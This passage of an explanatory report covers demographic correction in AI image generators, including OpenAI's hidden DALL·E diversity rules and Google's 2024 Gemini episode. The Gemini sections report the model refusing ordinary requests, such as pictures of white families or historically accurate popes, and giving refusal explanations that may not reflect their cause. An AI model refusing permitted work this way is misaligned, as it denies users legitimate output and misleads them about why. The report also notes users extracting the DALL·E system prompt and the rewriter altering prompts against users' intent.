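# Fixed demographic correction in AI image generators, and what content-moderation exceptions teach about avoiding over-correction

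## Why companies began to change who appears in generated images

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request into a picture. The best-known ones include OpenAI's DALL·E, Google's Gemini and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion. They can draw invented people, and a request rarely specifies everything about how those people look. Since 2022, several companies that run such programs have made demographic corrections, which are deliberate changes to the race, gender, age or skin tone of the people in the pictures, meant to offset a skew in what the underlying model draws.

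When a user asks for "a doctor", a company wants the images to show varied people, because doctors vary and the model, without correction, mostly draws one kind of person, but for "a German soldier in 1943" it wants people who look like those who served. One rule has to handle both requests, along with many others that no employee will ever read. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) puts the output of AI image generators at over 34 million pictures a day in December 2023.

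### From request to picture

In many systems, a language model expands the user's short prompt before passing it to the image model, a step known as prompt rewriting. When Baum and Villasenor typed "generate a banana" into DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024, the system first turned the phrase into a small paragraph about a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana with a glossy skin on a white background, then drew the picture from that. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's technical disclosure for the model, explains that ChatGPT fills in the details of vague requests to make the pictures more compelling. ChatGPT also enforces company policy at this step by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. So when OpenAI wanted to change who appeared in its pictures, it already had a step in which software edited the user's prompt.

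Users have had little control over this step. Microsoft tells developers who use DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service that they cannot disable or customize the rewriting, although the system returns the revised prompt with the image. Newer systems do more at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt while producing the final image.

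Next comes the image model. The systems in the early audits are diffusion models. In training, such a model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise to pictures; in use, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the text as a guide. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the chain compactly for systems in which a language model reads the request:

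e = f(u; s) and x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's request and s is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the language model. f turns u and s into e, a numerical representation of the text, and g turns e and the random noise ε into the picture x. Because the noise varies, one request can produce different people on different tries. The user controls only u, but a company that edits s changes e, and therefore the pictures, for every user.

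Last, a filter checks the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check by a language model before generation, a monitor on all input text and images, and a check of the final image before the user sees it. These checks look for violations of content policy, such as sexual or extremist material. They can block a picture, but they don't balance who appears in the ones that pass.

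### Requests that leave the person open

The prompt "a doctor" is under-specified because it leaves out details such as the person's gender. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, trace the problem to a difference between words and pictures. A realistic picture of "a boss addressing workers" can hardly avoid suggesting each person's gender, age and skin color, even though an English sentence describing the scene need not mention them. When a prompt omits these details, the model tends to rely on correlations in its training data, so if most of the bosses there were men, it will probably draw a man.

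Hutchinson and colleagues consider two ways to handle a vague prompt. The system can make the picture as vague as the text, for example by showing a stick figure or a person who faces away from the viewer, or it can return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings. The first is not much use to somebody who wants a portrait of a doctor. The second works well when the user gets several pictures at once. If the system returns one picture at a time, the variety exists only across many requests, where an auditor can measure it but the individual user cannot see it.

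When a prompt doesn't specify a person's demographics, the model's choices can look arbitrary. In January 2026, Balestri generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial models for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, using four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time, but "a human being" produced 99.2% men and "someone" produced 72.5% women. An automatic classifier labeled over 96% of all the faces white, though the skin tones Balestri measured in the Gemini pictures ranged more widely than that label suggests, and makeup and lighting may account for part of the range. The two models favored opposite genders overall when given the same phrases, which makes it hard to call either result neutral.

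When a prompt leaves out details about a person, the model fills in attractiveness as well as race and gender. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures to compare, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people. In all 27, the two main automated measures of attractiveness scored faces from prompts for White people higher than faces from prompts for Black people, and the gap was larger than in real photographs. Changing how many Black people appear would not remove that gap.

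### What the early audits found

The main early audit was *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which tested DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers requested a "photo portrait" of a worker in each of 146 occupations from a US government list. They generated many images for each occupation, including 210 from each system for "laboratory technician".

The researchers did not want software to assign a gender or ethnicity to people who do not exist, so they compared the occupational portraits with reference pictures. They generated 2,040 of these pictures from 68 prompts, each naming a gender and an ethnicity, in every combination on their list. Software grouped the pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and the researchers matched each portrait to the cluster it most resembled. One cluster, made up largely of pictures from prompts for white men,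 accounted for 40.1% of all the portraits.

To compare the portraits with the real workforce, they ranked the occupations by the percentage of US workers in each who are women and divided the list into fifths. The table gives the percentage of portraits in clusters where "woman" was a prominent word in the reference prompts.

| Occupations, by share of women | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
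|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

The share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits was close to their share of the workforce in the occupations with the fewest and the most women, but well below it in occupations where men and women are about equally common, so those occupations looked male. The pattern for race was similar. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce is Black, but clusters associated with the word "Black" contained only 16.8% of the portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% of those from DALL·E 2.

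The DALL·E 2 column may not show how an uncorrected model behaves. OpenAI had announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to diversify the people in DALL·E 2's images, and Luccioni and colleagues, who could access the system only through its API, could not tell whether the technique was being applied to their requests. The two Stable Diffusion columns are the safer baseline because those models can be inspected.

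For *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each of a range of short descriptions. The software developers in its pictures were white and male more often than real American developers are, and "a person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues argued that this matters because psychologists have found that repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, makes social categories more fixed in people's minds, and that stereotypes predict discrimination and hostility. This argument relies on studies of other kinds of images. More direct evidence that generated faces affect how people treat each other came later, from a study of attractiveness. In a simulated hiring task with 570 participants, Alvero and colleagues found that people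 who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable.

Companies acted in response to findings like these and to press investigations with similar results. OpenAI also found that the people in pictures from an early trial of DALL·E 3 were mostly white, young and female, and it changed the rewriting step in response.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that newer general-purpose and photorealistic models have improved somewhat, which it attributes to larger datasets, better architectures and more careful curation. But *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of occupational prompts in English and German, still found a skew toward white faces in every model tested, and the skew was stronger in German. If a company stopped correcting for this today, its model would probably still produce a narrow range of people for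 "a doctor".

### Where a company can intervene

A company can make a demographic correction in the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the rewritten prompt, or the selection among finished pictures.

Much of the skew comes from training data, and careless filtering can add to it. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its data, it removed a disproportionate number of images of women, because women were over-represented in the images the filter caught. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones, which reduced the bias against drawing women. A change to the data takes effect only when the company trains a model on it.

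Adjusting the weights of an existing model takes less work, but it still requires suitable data and computing power. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 36 papers, warns that this kind of retraining can also lower image quality or make a model lose things it had learned.

Selection means generating more pictures than the user will see and choosing a balanced set. The number of extra pictures needed depends on how rarely the model produces the underrepresented groups. GPT Image 1.5 produced 6 faces that the classifier labeled Asian among the 1,600 in Balestri's sample. At that rate, the company would have to generate about 270 pictures, on average, to get one face labeled Asian. The Gemini model produced no faces labeled Asian or Black.

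A company can rewrite prompts without changing the image model, by editing its instructions to a language model already in the pipeline. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with only a tuned system prompt for rewriting. A second rewriting pass by GPT-4 had scored higher on its internal test of desired behavior (75.3 against 64.0), but OpenAI left it out, citing latency and complexity. Even a fairly elaborate version can add little computation. Park and colleagues built one in which the language model writes new fairness instructions for each request, and the whole process took 1.05 times as much computation as before on one image model and 1.23 times as much on another.

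Rewriting prompts takes few resources but gives weak control over the image. The rewriter changes only the prompt, and the image model may not follow it. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", they got darker-skinned people with blue eyes. If the rewriter leaves out a trait, the image model's defaults determine it. Baum and Villasenor got 20 pictures of "a successful person" from DALL·E 3. None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

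The rewriter can also add its own stereotypes. Park and colleagues compared four image models that use a language model to read the request with four that do not, and found more demographic skew in the first group. The groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone is weak evidence that the language model causes the skew. In a more telling test, the researchers removed the default system prompt from the same models, and gendered words became much rarer in the text they decoded from the models' internal representations.

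A rule that rewrites prompts can also over-correct, or apply to requests where it shouldn't. Wan and colleagues report "overshooting" from fairness instructions in prompts, and point to the Gemini controversy of February 2024, when Google's system drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. An instruction to add variety whenever a prompt mentions people without giving their race will apply to those soldiers as well as to doctors.

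### Three kinds of default, and the override

Every correction needs a target distribution, the mix of people it aims to produce, and the audits cannot supply one. For the occupations with the most women, Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures did well when compared with the American workforce but badly when compared with an even split. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, illustrate the choice with the prompt "a doctor". A language model that looked up statistics for them proposed 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. For prompts without reliable statistics, they give equal shares to six skin types. The target also depends on place because, as Baum and Villasenor note, a realistic street in Reykjavik has different people in it from one in Tokyo.

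Companies can decide who appears in generated images in three ways. A fixed correction applies one rule, set by the company, to every request in a broad class, such as all requests for a person of unstated race. With a context-conditioned default, the system applies, changes or drops its rule depending on the subject of the request, so it can treat a request for a doctor differently from one for a soldier. A user-adjustable default is one the user can see and change, through a setting or by choosing among options. In the system Nizam and Davis built, for example, the user picks the target.

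Social networks and other content platforms have long dealt with a related problem, which arises when a general rule gives a bad result in a particular case. One of their remedies is the policy override, which sets aside the rule's result in that case but keeps the rule in force. For example, a librarian might cancel the late fee of a borrower who was in the hospital but still charge everyone else. If the library then adds an exception for hospital stays to its fee policy, that is a rule revision. If it publicly posts its reasons in either case, that is a published precedent, which lets later borrowers compare their own situations with the earlier one.

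## OpenAI's fixed diversity rules, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI applied a fixed correction to DALL·E 2 in July 2022 and another to DALL·E 3 in October 2023. These are the most fully documented examples, although OpenAI publicly described them only in outline and users worked out much of the rest.

### Hidden words in DALL·E 2

In April 2022, OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 to a limited number of people, some of whom reported biased images. On July 18, OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in its images "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It took effect "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in OpenAI's example, "firefighter". The announcement did not explain what the technique did to such a prompt.

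OpenAI reported one result, that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was on. This figure measures users' impressions, and OpenAI gave no baseline for it. If the company compared shares of users, at most 8.3% had called the earlier images diverse, because twelve times any larger share would exceed 100%. The result doesn't show whether the new images matched the world's population, which was the stated aim, or how often the technique changed an image that was already right.

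Users found the mechanism almost at once. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that on the day of the announcement, a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells". It drew people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa" and "black", none of which Baio had typed. When software adds "black" to a complete request such as "a firefighter", the user sees only a Black firefighter. Baio's request stopped where the sign's text should go, so the model drew the added words on the sign.

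New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) gave more examples. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered another unfinished prompt, for a person holding a sign, and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". His request for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". A stick figure has no visible race, so OpenAI was already applying the rule to requests where it served no purpose.

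A spokesperson for OpenAI told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". By this description, the system had a single target distribution, so requests for a nurse, a chief executive and a firefighter in Norway would all get the same weights, regardless of who actually does those jobs.

In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from the same month, a user objected that the company was changing prompts without consent and could spoil the results for people who choose their words for a precise effect. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how much bias the model had inherited.

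### What the added words left alone

Offert and Phan, two scholars of media and technology, objected to the method itself, writing that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user." In the notation of the previous section, the added words change e, the numerical representation of the text, but not g, the model that turns e into a picture. Without the added words, g generates the same mix of people as before.

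They think the model's tendency to produce white faces reflects, quite accurately, the whiteness that has long dominated Western visual culture, rather than a statistical error, and that hidden keywords conceal this without addressing it. They also point out that the fix coincided with OpenAI turning DALL·E 2 into a commercial product. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford made a similar complaint to New Scientist, calling the update a "sticking plaster".

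A later version of *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) extended the argument to DALL·E 3 and to the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini drew in early 2024. Offert and Phan call those pictures an "undercorrection" because the rewritten prompts depict a past without the racial injustice that skewed the models. Others called the pictures an overcorrection.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but the correction may still have been worth making. Offert and Phan themselves acknowledge that a user comparing pictures from before and after July 18 would have seen a concrete improvement. If stereotyped pictures do harm by affecting the people who see them, changing the pictures helps, regardless of what the model's weights contain.

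The objection is stronger for stereotypes that adding a word like "female" or "Black" cannot correct. In November 2022, four months after the change, Bianchi and colleagues published *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. The paper shows several such stereotypes in DALL·E's pictures. Its images of "a family in Kenya" included signs of poverty that those of "a family in California" did not. The prompt "a woman in a room full of people" produced a crowd with no visible disabilities, but when the prompt described the woman as disabled, several people around her were also in wheelchairs.

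### A stated policy for DALL·E 3

OpenAI announced the correction as a policy with DALL·E 3, writing in the system card that it had "consciously chosen" to show more varied people when a prompt doesn't specify a group's makeup. ChatGPT, which already expanded users' requests, now also had to specify who the people were. The card gives the example of "A portrait of a veterinarian", which ChatGPT turned into several detailed scenes, and shows the resulting pictures before and after OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions.

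OpenAI calls adding details to a prompt "grounding". For instance, "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" is more grounded than "a cat dancing to music", and the image model follows it more predictably. ChatGPT was supposed to transform only ungrounded prompts.

Describing one person in a prompt does not control how the model depicts the others. OpenAI tested a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, stating only the guitarist's ethnicity. The model tended to make the violinist Asian when the guitarist was Asian, but it did not show the same tendency when he was African. A company that wants to control who appears in an image therefore has a reason to describe each person separately.

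Whether rewriting occurred depended on how much the user had specified, not on the picture's subject. That makes it a fixed correction, even though OpenAI describes it as conditional.

OpenAI admitted that the method caused what it calls "over-grounding", especially in early versions. ChatGPT changed details the user had given or added ones that didn't belong. Sometimes it put people into scenes that had none, or gave human attributes to nonhuman things. In one of the card's examples, a picture of tiny potato kings in a potato palace, the rewritten prompt placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

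Even a well-placed word meant only to describe a person could also change the setting. The card compares two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one includes the word "Japanese". Adding the word changed the man's ethnicity but also transformed the blurred park behind him.

The card also acknowledges that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what the user wants. It adds that the resulting mix of people may not match the population of "every, or even any," particular culture or region.

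OpenAI compared six setups on an internal test. Each used either the original system prompt or one tuned for the new policy, and some also had a second language model rewrite the image prompt again.

| Second rewriting step | Untuned system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (used at launch) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding a second rewriting step raised it by more than 10 points with either prompt, so the untuned prompt with this step scored higher than the tuned prompt without it. OpenAI launched the tuned prompt without the second step for speed and simplicity, although it scored second-lowest of the six systems.

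The scores are hard to interpret beyond that ranking, and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. They combine accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent what the company calls its "idealized behavior". The demographic evaluations check whether the system adds race and gender to the prompts that should have them, and which races and genders it adds. Because the table merges everything into one number, readers can't tell how often the launch version failed to add demographics to a prompt that needed them, such as one for a doctor, and how often it added people to a prompt that didn't, such as one for a potato kingdom.

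### The instructions that users recovered

OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave ChatGPT for DALL·E 3, but users extracted them within weeks of the launch. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed a full copy and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. The text is probably genuine, since different accounts produced the same wording. Willison (2023) obtained it independently and argued in *Now add a walrus* that language models rarely invent such text because they are very good at repeating what they have just received.

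As Willison describes, users in October 2023 could click on a picture to see the rewritten prompt behind it. They could not see the rule that produced the rewriting, or its exceptions.

In the October copy, ChatGPT had to "include DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" in all images with people. Several clauses limited this:

- "Adjust only human descriptions" would, if ChatGPT obeyed it, protect the potatoes.
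- "Don't alter memes, fictional character origins, or unseen people" set aside some requests by subject.
- ChatGPT had to keep the number of people the user asked for and "maintain the original prompt's intent".
- Its choices had to be "grounded in reality".

None of these clauses mentions history. "Grounded in reality" might have covered a soldier in 1943, but the example that follows it in the instructions suggests otherwise: "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race." Since soldiering is an occupation, a language model could reasonably interpret the two sentences together to mean that realism required a mixed army. There is no record of how often ChatGPT interpreted them this way, and its general knowledge may often have prevented it.

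The instructions about real people could bring more requests under the diversity rule. To keep DALL·E 3 from drawing celebrities, OpenAI told ChatGPT to replace a named person with a generic description that preserved only gender and physique. In an example from the system card, ChatGPT changed a request for LeBron James as a jockey to one for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. The user had named a Black man, but the new prompt didn't specify race, so the diversity rule as written now applied to it. ChatGPT didn't always remove race. In another of the card's examples, it replaced Nelson Mandela with "a well-respected elderly black politician".

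### Equal probability as arithmetic

By late November 2023, OpenAI had added an equal-probability target to its DALL-E system prompt. *Dalle System prompt 27-11* (Kotrotsos, 2023), a saved copy of the prompt, includes a clause that was absent in October: "Use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability." The clause then lists six sample descents (Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White) and repeats that all should be equally likely. sinsunsan (2023) posted the same wording on December 6 in *You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI*. Derek Leben, who co-wrote a February 2024 post with Vincent Conitzer on the University of Oxford's AI ethics site, obtained it again in mid-December.

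In everyday American usage "Caucasian" and "White" mean the same thing, so the list counts white people twice. Suppose that ChatGPT followed the clause literally and picked one of the six labels at random for each person. The chance of a white person would be

2/6 = 1/3

and the chance of each of the other four groups would be 1/6. For four separate pictures of one person each, the chance that all four people are white would be

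(1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or about 1.2%,

and the chance that none of them is white would be (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or about 20%. The November copy also limited ChatGPT to one picture per request, where the October version had made four by default, so a user would have had to ask four times to see this variety.

The rule has stranger effects when several people appear together, because it applies to each of them separately. Under the same assumption, the four members of a family would all belong to one group with probability

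(1/3)⁴ + 4 × (1/6)⁴ = 5/324,

or about once in 65 tries. Real families share ancestry far more often than that, so the rule would make most pictures of families unrealistic even if every individual in them were plausible.

These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of what ChatGPT did. The clause lists its six labels as "some examples", and ChatGPT went beyond them. When Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer in December 2023, the rewritten prompt specified a young East Asian man, a descent that isn't on the list. A language model told to use equal probabilities also may not produce them.

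Still, the clause differs greatly from the DALL·E 2 rule. In 2022 OpenAI's stated weights followed the world's population, but by the end of 2023 its instructions called for equal shares regardless of population. Conitzer and Leben distinguish four possible targets and place equal probability at the opposite extreme from no correction. The 2023 instructions also called for choices "grounded in reality", but ChatGPT had no guidance on what to do when the real proportions were unequal.

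### The rule disappears

In January 2024, about a month after Leben's copy, Conitzer found that the diversity rule was gone from ChatGPT's instructions. The rule's limiting clauses about fictional characters and unseen people were removed with it. *ChatGPT base prompt* (webchick, 2024), a copy dated February 7 and posted on GitHub, doesn't contain the rule either.

OpenAI did not say why it deleted the diversity rules, and Conitzer and Leben write that they cannot be sure of the reason. The Gemini controversy can't have been the cause, since it began in February, after the deletion. Conitzer and Leben write that the new instructions seem aimed more at keeping OpenAI out of legal trouble, but the clauses on artists' styles and copyrighted characters had the same wording in the November copy. Apart from looser rules on depicting real people, the deletion was the main change to the image policy.

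Conitzer and Leben report "obvious effects" on the pictures, using requests for a bunch of basketball players and a bunch of scientists as examples. One would expect these effects from Offert and Phan's objection. OpenAI had put the correction in the instructions and could remove it by deleting a paragraph, which left ChatGPT's users with pictures that reflected more of the image model's own tendencies.

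Even after the deletion, developers who used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API, the interface for other programs, still had their prompts demographically rewritten. In *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a forum post written after the Gemini affair, a developer describes an app that illustrates childhood memories. The prompt described a farm in the early 1990s, a boy with his parents and younger brother, and a passing driver. The rewritten version made the boy Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black, his brother white and the driver Middle-Eastern. The developer added that the picture itself didn't show much of this variety.

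In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, another developer asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt made Kate Caucasian and her four friends Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle-Eastern.

In both rewrites, each of the five people got a different one of the five distinct groups on ChatGPT's list. If each person's label were drawn independently, with every label equally likely, a scene would come out that way only about 3% of the time. So the rewriter was probably spreading the labels across the people in a scene, which guarantees a mixed group, while independent draws only make one likely. But two examples are weak evidence, and the developers may have posted them because they were extreme. A mixed group of friends in a kitchen is plausible, but the farm family's mix would require an unusual family history.

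Other participants in the pizza thread defended the rewriting. One replied that developers could avoid it by stating the ethnicity they wanted. Another called it the least bad option until training data improves, and considered the occasional South Asian dark elf a minor drawback. The developer who started the thread mostly wanted OpenAI to publish the rule.

Official descriptions of the API's prompt rewriting were brief. OpenAI's documentation, as a user quotes it in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, said the company rewrote prompts "for safety reasons, and to add more detail", which doesn't mention diversity. Microsoft's *Default content safety policies*, documentation from 2024 for the same model on Azure, listed "diversity" among the risk categories that the rewriting addressed.

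### What DALL·E 3 drew

Audits of DALL·E 3 found mixed results. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared 1,016 pictures from DALL·E 3 with 1,016 from Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts that didn't specify the person's demographics. A classifier labeled 49% of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures Caucasian, against 89% for Stable Diffusion XL. But it labeled only 12% of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures female and 74% male, with the rest unclear. The pictures varied much more by race than by gender, although the instructions to ChatGPT treated the two alike.

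Medical prompts produced the opposite gender skew. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, DALL·E 3 depicted 78.3% of adult critical care physicians as women, while the real share among American attending physicians is 27.3%. For pediatric critical care, it depicted 77.3% as women, against a real share of 49.6%. The real shares differ by 22 points, but DALL·E 3's differ by only one. Stable Diffusion 3.0 depicted 19.7% women for adult care and about 60% for pediatric care, which matches the direction of the real difference.

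The evidence doesn't justify attributing the 78.3% to the diversity rule. The early version of DALL·E 3 already produced mostly images of women before OpenAI tuned the rewriting. The study also included Stable Diffusion 3.0, which came out in 2024, so its tests probably took place after OpenAI had removed the rule from ChatGPT. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) likewise found that DALL·E produced significantly more women than men for almost every prompt, and suggested OpenAI's changes to prompts as a possible cause. Separating the rule's effect from the model's would require running the same prompts with the rule on and off.

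The rule's removal created something close to that experiment. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* used neutral health-care prompts in ChatGPT in December 2023, when the rule was still in force, and again in April 2024. The published pictures are from April, and the nurses caring for patients in them are always women. This is consistent with a model whose learned associations were no longer being corrected, but OpenAI may have changed other parts of the system between the two dates.

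Prompt rewriting itself continued to affect who and what appeared in images. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the revised prompts that OpenAI's system returned for people of various nationalities doing everyday activities. The revised prompts still contained words such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic" that were absent from the original prompts. Of the revised prompts for cooking, 88.46% contained the word "traditional".

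## The 2024 failures at Google, Adobe and Meta

Most complaints about OpenAI's rules had come from developers, researchers and a few reporters. Google's failure in February 2024 was far more public. The New York Post put the story on its cover, and Google withdrew the feature. Reporters tried similar requests on Meta's and Adobe's generators and within three weeks had found the same kind of picture.

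### Gemini from launch to relaunch

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on February 1, 2024, the date of its announcement, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*. The chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, generated images with Google's Imagen 2 model.

The first complaint to spread widely was about pictures of present-day people. 9to5Google traces the dispute to a post on X showing Gemini's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women, all with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product management for Gemini, pointed out that such pictures were not incorrect, since women who look like that live in all four countries. Other users then asked Gemini for pictures of historical groups. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the four subjects that went viral were America's Founding Fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers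 in 1943, all drawn mostly as people of color.

The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures on social media, but reporters got similar results. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, reports that a colleague at The Verge asked Gemini's mobile app for a German soldier from 1943 and received what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson found that right-wing accounts were responsible for much of the pictures' spread. But some critics accepted Google's aim, including one person who posted the soldier pictures and wrote that portraying diversity was good "in certain cases".

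Users also found that Gemini refused to draw white people. In tests described in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, Gemini declined to show a picture of a white person on the grounds that this "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". It also declined to show a Black person, but offered pictures celebrating Black achievement instead, then showed Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and others. It declined a request for the equivalent pictures of white people. Users on X reported that it drew a Black family but not a white one, and Black and Hispanic scientists but not a "Caucasian" or "European" one.

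Gemini's explanations for its refusals are weak evidence of company policy, even though they read like it. A language model generates an explanation for a refusal the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the actual cause.

Google first responded on February 21, in a statement from Krawczyk that VentureBeat printed in full. Krawczyk wrote that Google would keep reflecting its global user base in images for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but that "historical contexts have more nuance to them" and needed further tuning. In effect, Krawczyk was promising a default that would depend on context. Some users saw the pictures improve during their tests. The next morning, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people at all, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*.

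On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologized and gave a fuller explanation in a post. Three days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Barcelona that a well-intended feature "was applied, it turns out, too bluntly". According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024), Hassabis hoped to have it back within a few weeks. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on February 27 that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* lists the changes he promised, including new product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

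The pause lasted six months rather than a few weeks. On August 28, Google announced a new image model, Imagen 3, in *New in Gemini* and said that paying subscribers would soon be able to generate people again, at first only in English. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". The only principle it spelled out was that users stay in control and can ask for changes if the first picture is wrong. Gemini still would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals or minors. The announcement included no test results for pictures of people and no explanation of how Gemini would now distinguish a historical request from an open-ended one.

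Imagen 3 reached all Gemini users in October, but PhoneArena's *All Gemini users around the world get access to Imagen 3* notes that only paying users could still generate images of people. Tess Ryan reported that free users began to get this feature in February 2025, a year after the original launch.

### Two faults in Google's explanation

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google attributed the episode to two faults. The tuning meant to vary who appeared in Gemini's pictures "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also grown "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

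Raghavan also said that users may well want a range of people when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. But if they ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, he said Gemini should show what they describe.

By that standard, the soldiers, Founding Fathers, popes and Vikings of color belong to the first fault. So do the pictures Robertson got for "a US senator from the 1800s", which appeared to show three women of color and an Asian American man. The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922. Quartz reported a more telling case, in which Gemini produced a female ruler and racially diverse men even though the user had asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king".

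The refusals to draw white families and white scientists belong to the second fault, as do Gemini's refusals to draw Vikings for one Verge reporter and an American president from the 1800s for Robertson. VentureBeat reported further refusals to draw German soldiers in the 1930s and a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Those two subjects are not harmless, and a company might choose to block them. Some of the historical refusals may have been hasty fixes, since Robertson was testing on the day Google promised to fix the problem immediately.

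Both faults could appear in one conversation. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that a tester asked Gemini for "Popes throughout the ages" and got images of people of color. When the tester asked for historically accurate popes, Gemini refused to produce anything.

Two of the complaints don't fit Raghavan's account so well. The first concerns "a German woman", an open request of the kind for which Google wanted a range of people. A set of pictures in which every woman has darker skin offers little range. The post that started the dispute may have been unrepresentative, because Robertson's own request for an American woman returned a set that included two white-looking women. The second complaint is that Gemini treated groups differently. Excess caution can explain why it refused to draw a white family, but not why it then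 drew a Black one. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse any particular group, but he did not explain the difference. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, took Google's earlier statement as a strong hint that the refusals were a bug and not a policy. His inference seems likely to be right.

### What "tuning" may have meant

Raghavan's post does not include a prompt-rewriting instruction or specify which part of the system Google had tuned. "Tuned" could refer to a change to the image model's weights, the language model's weights or the language model's instructions.

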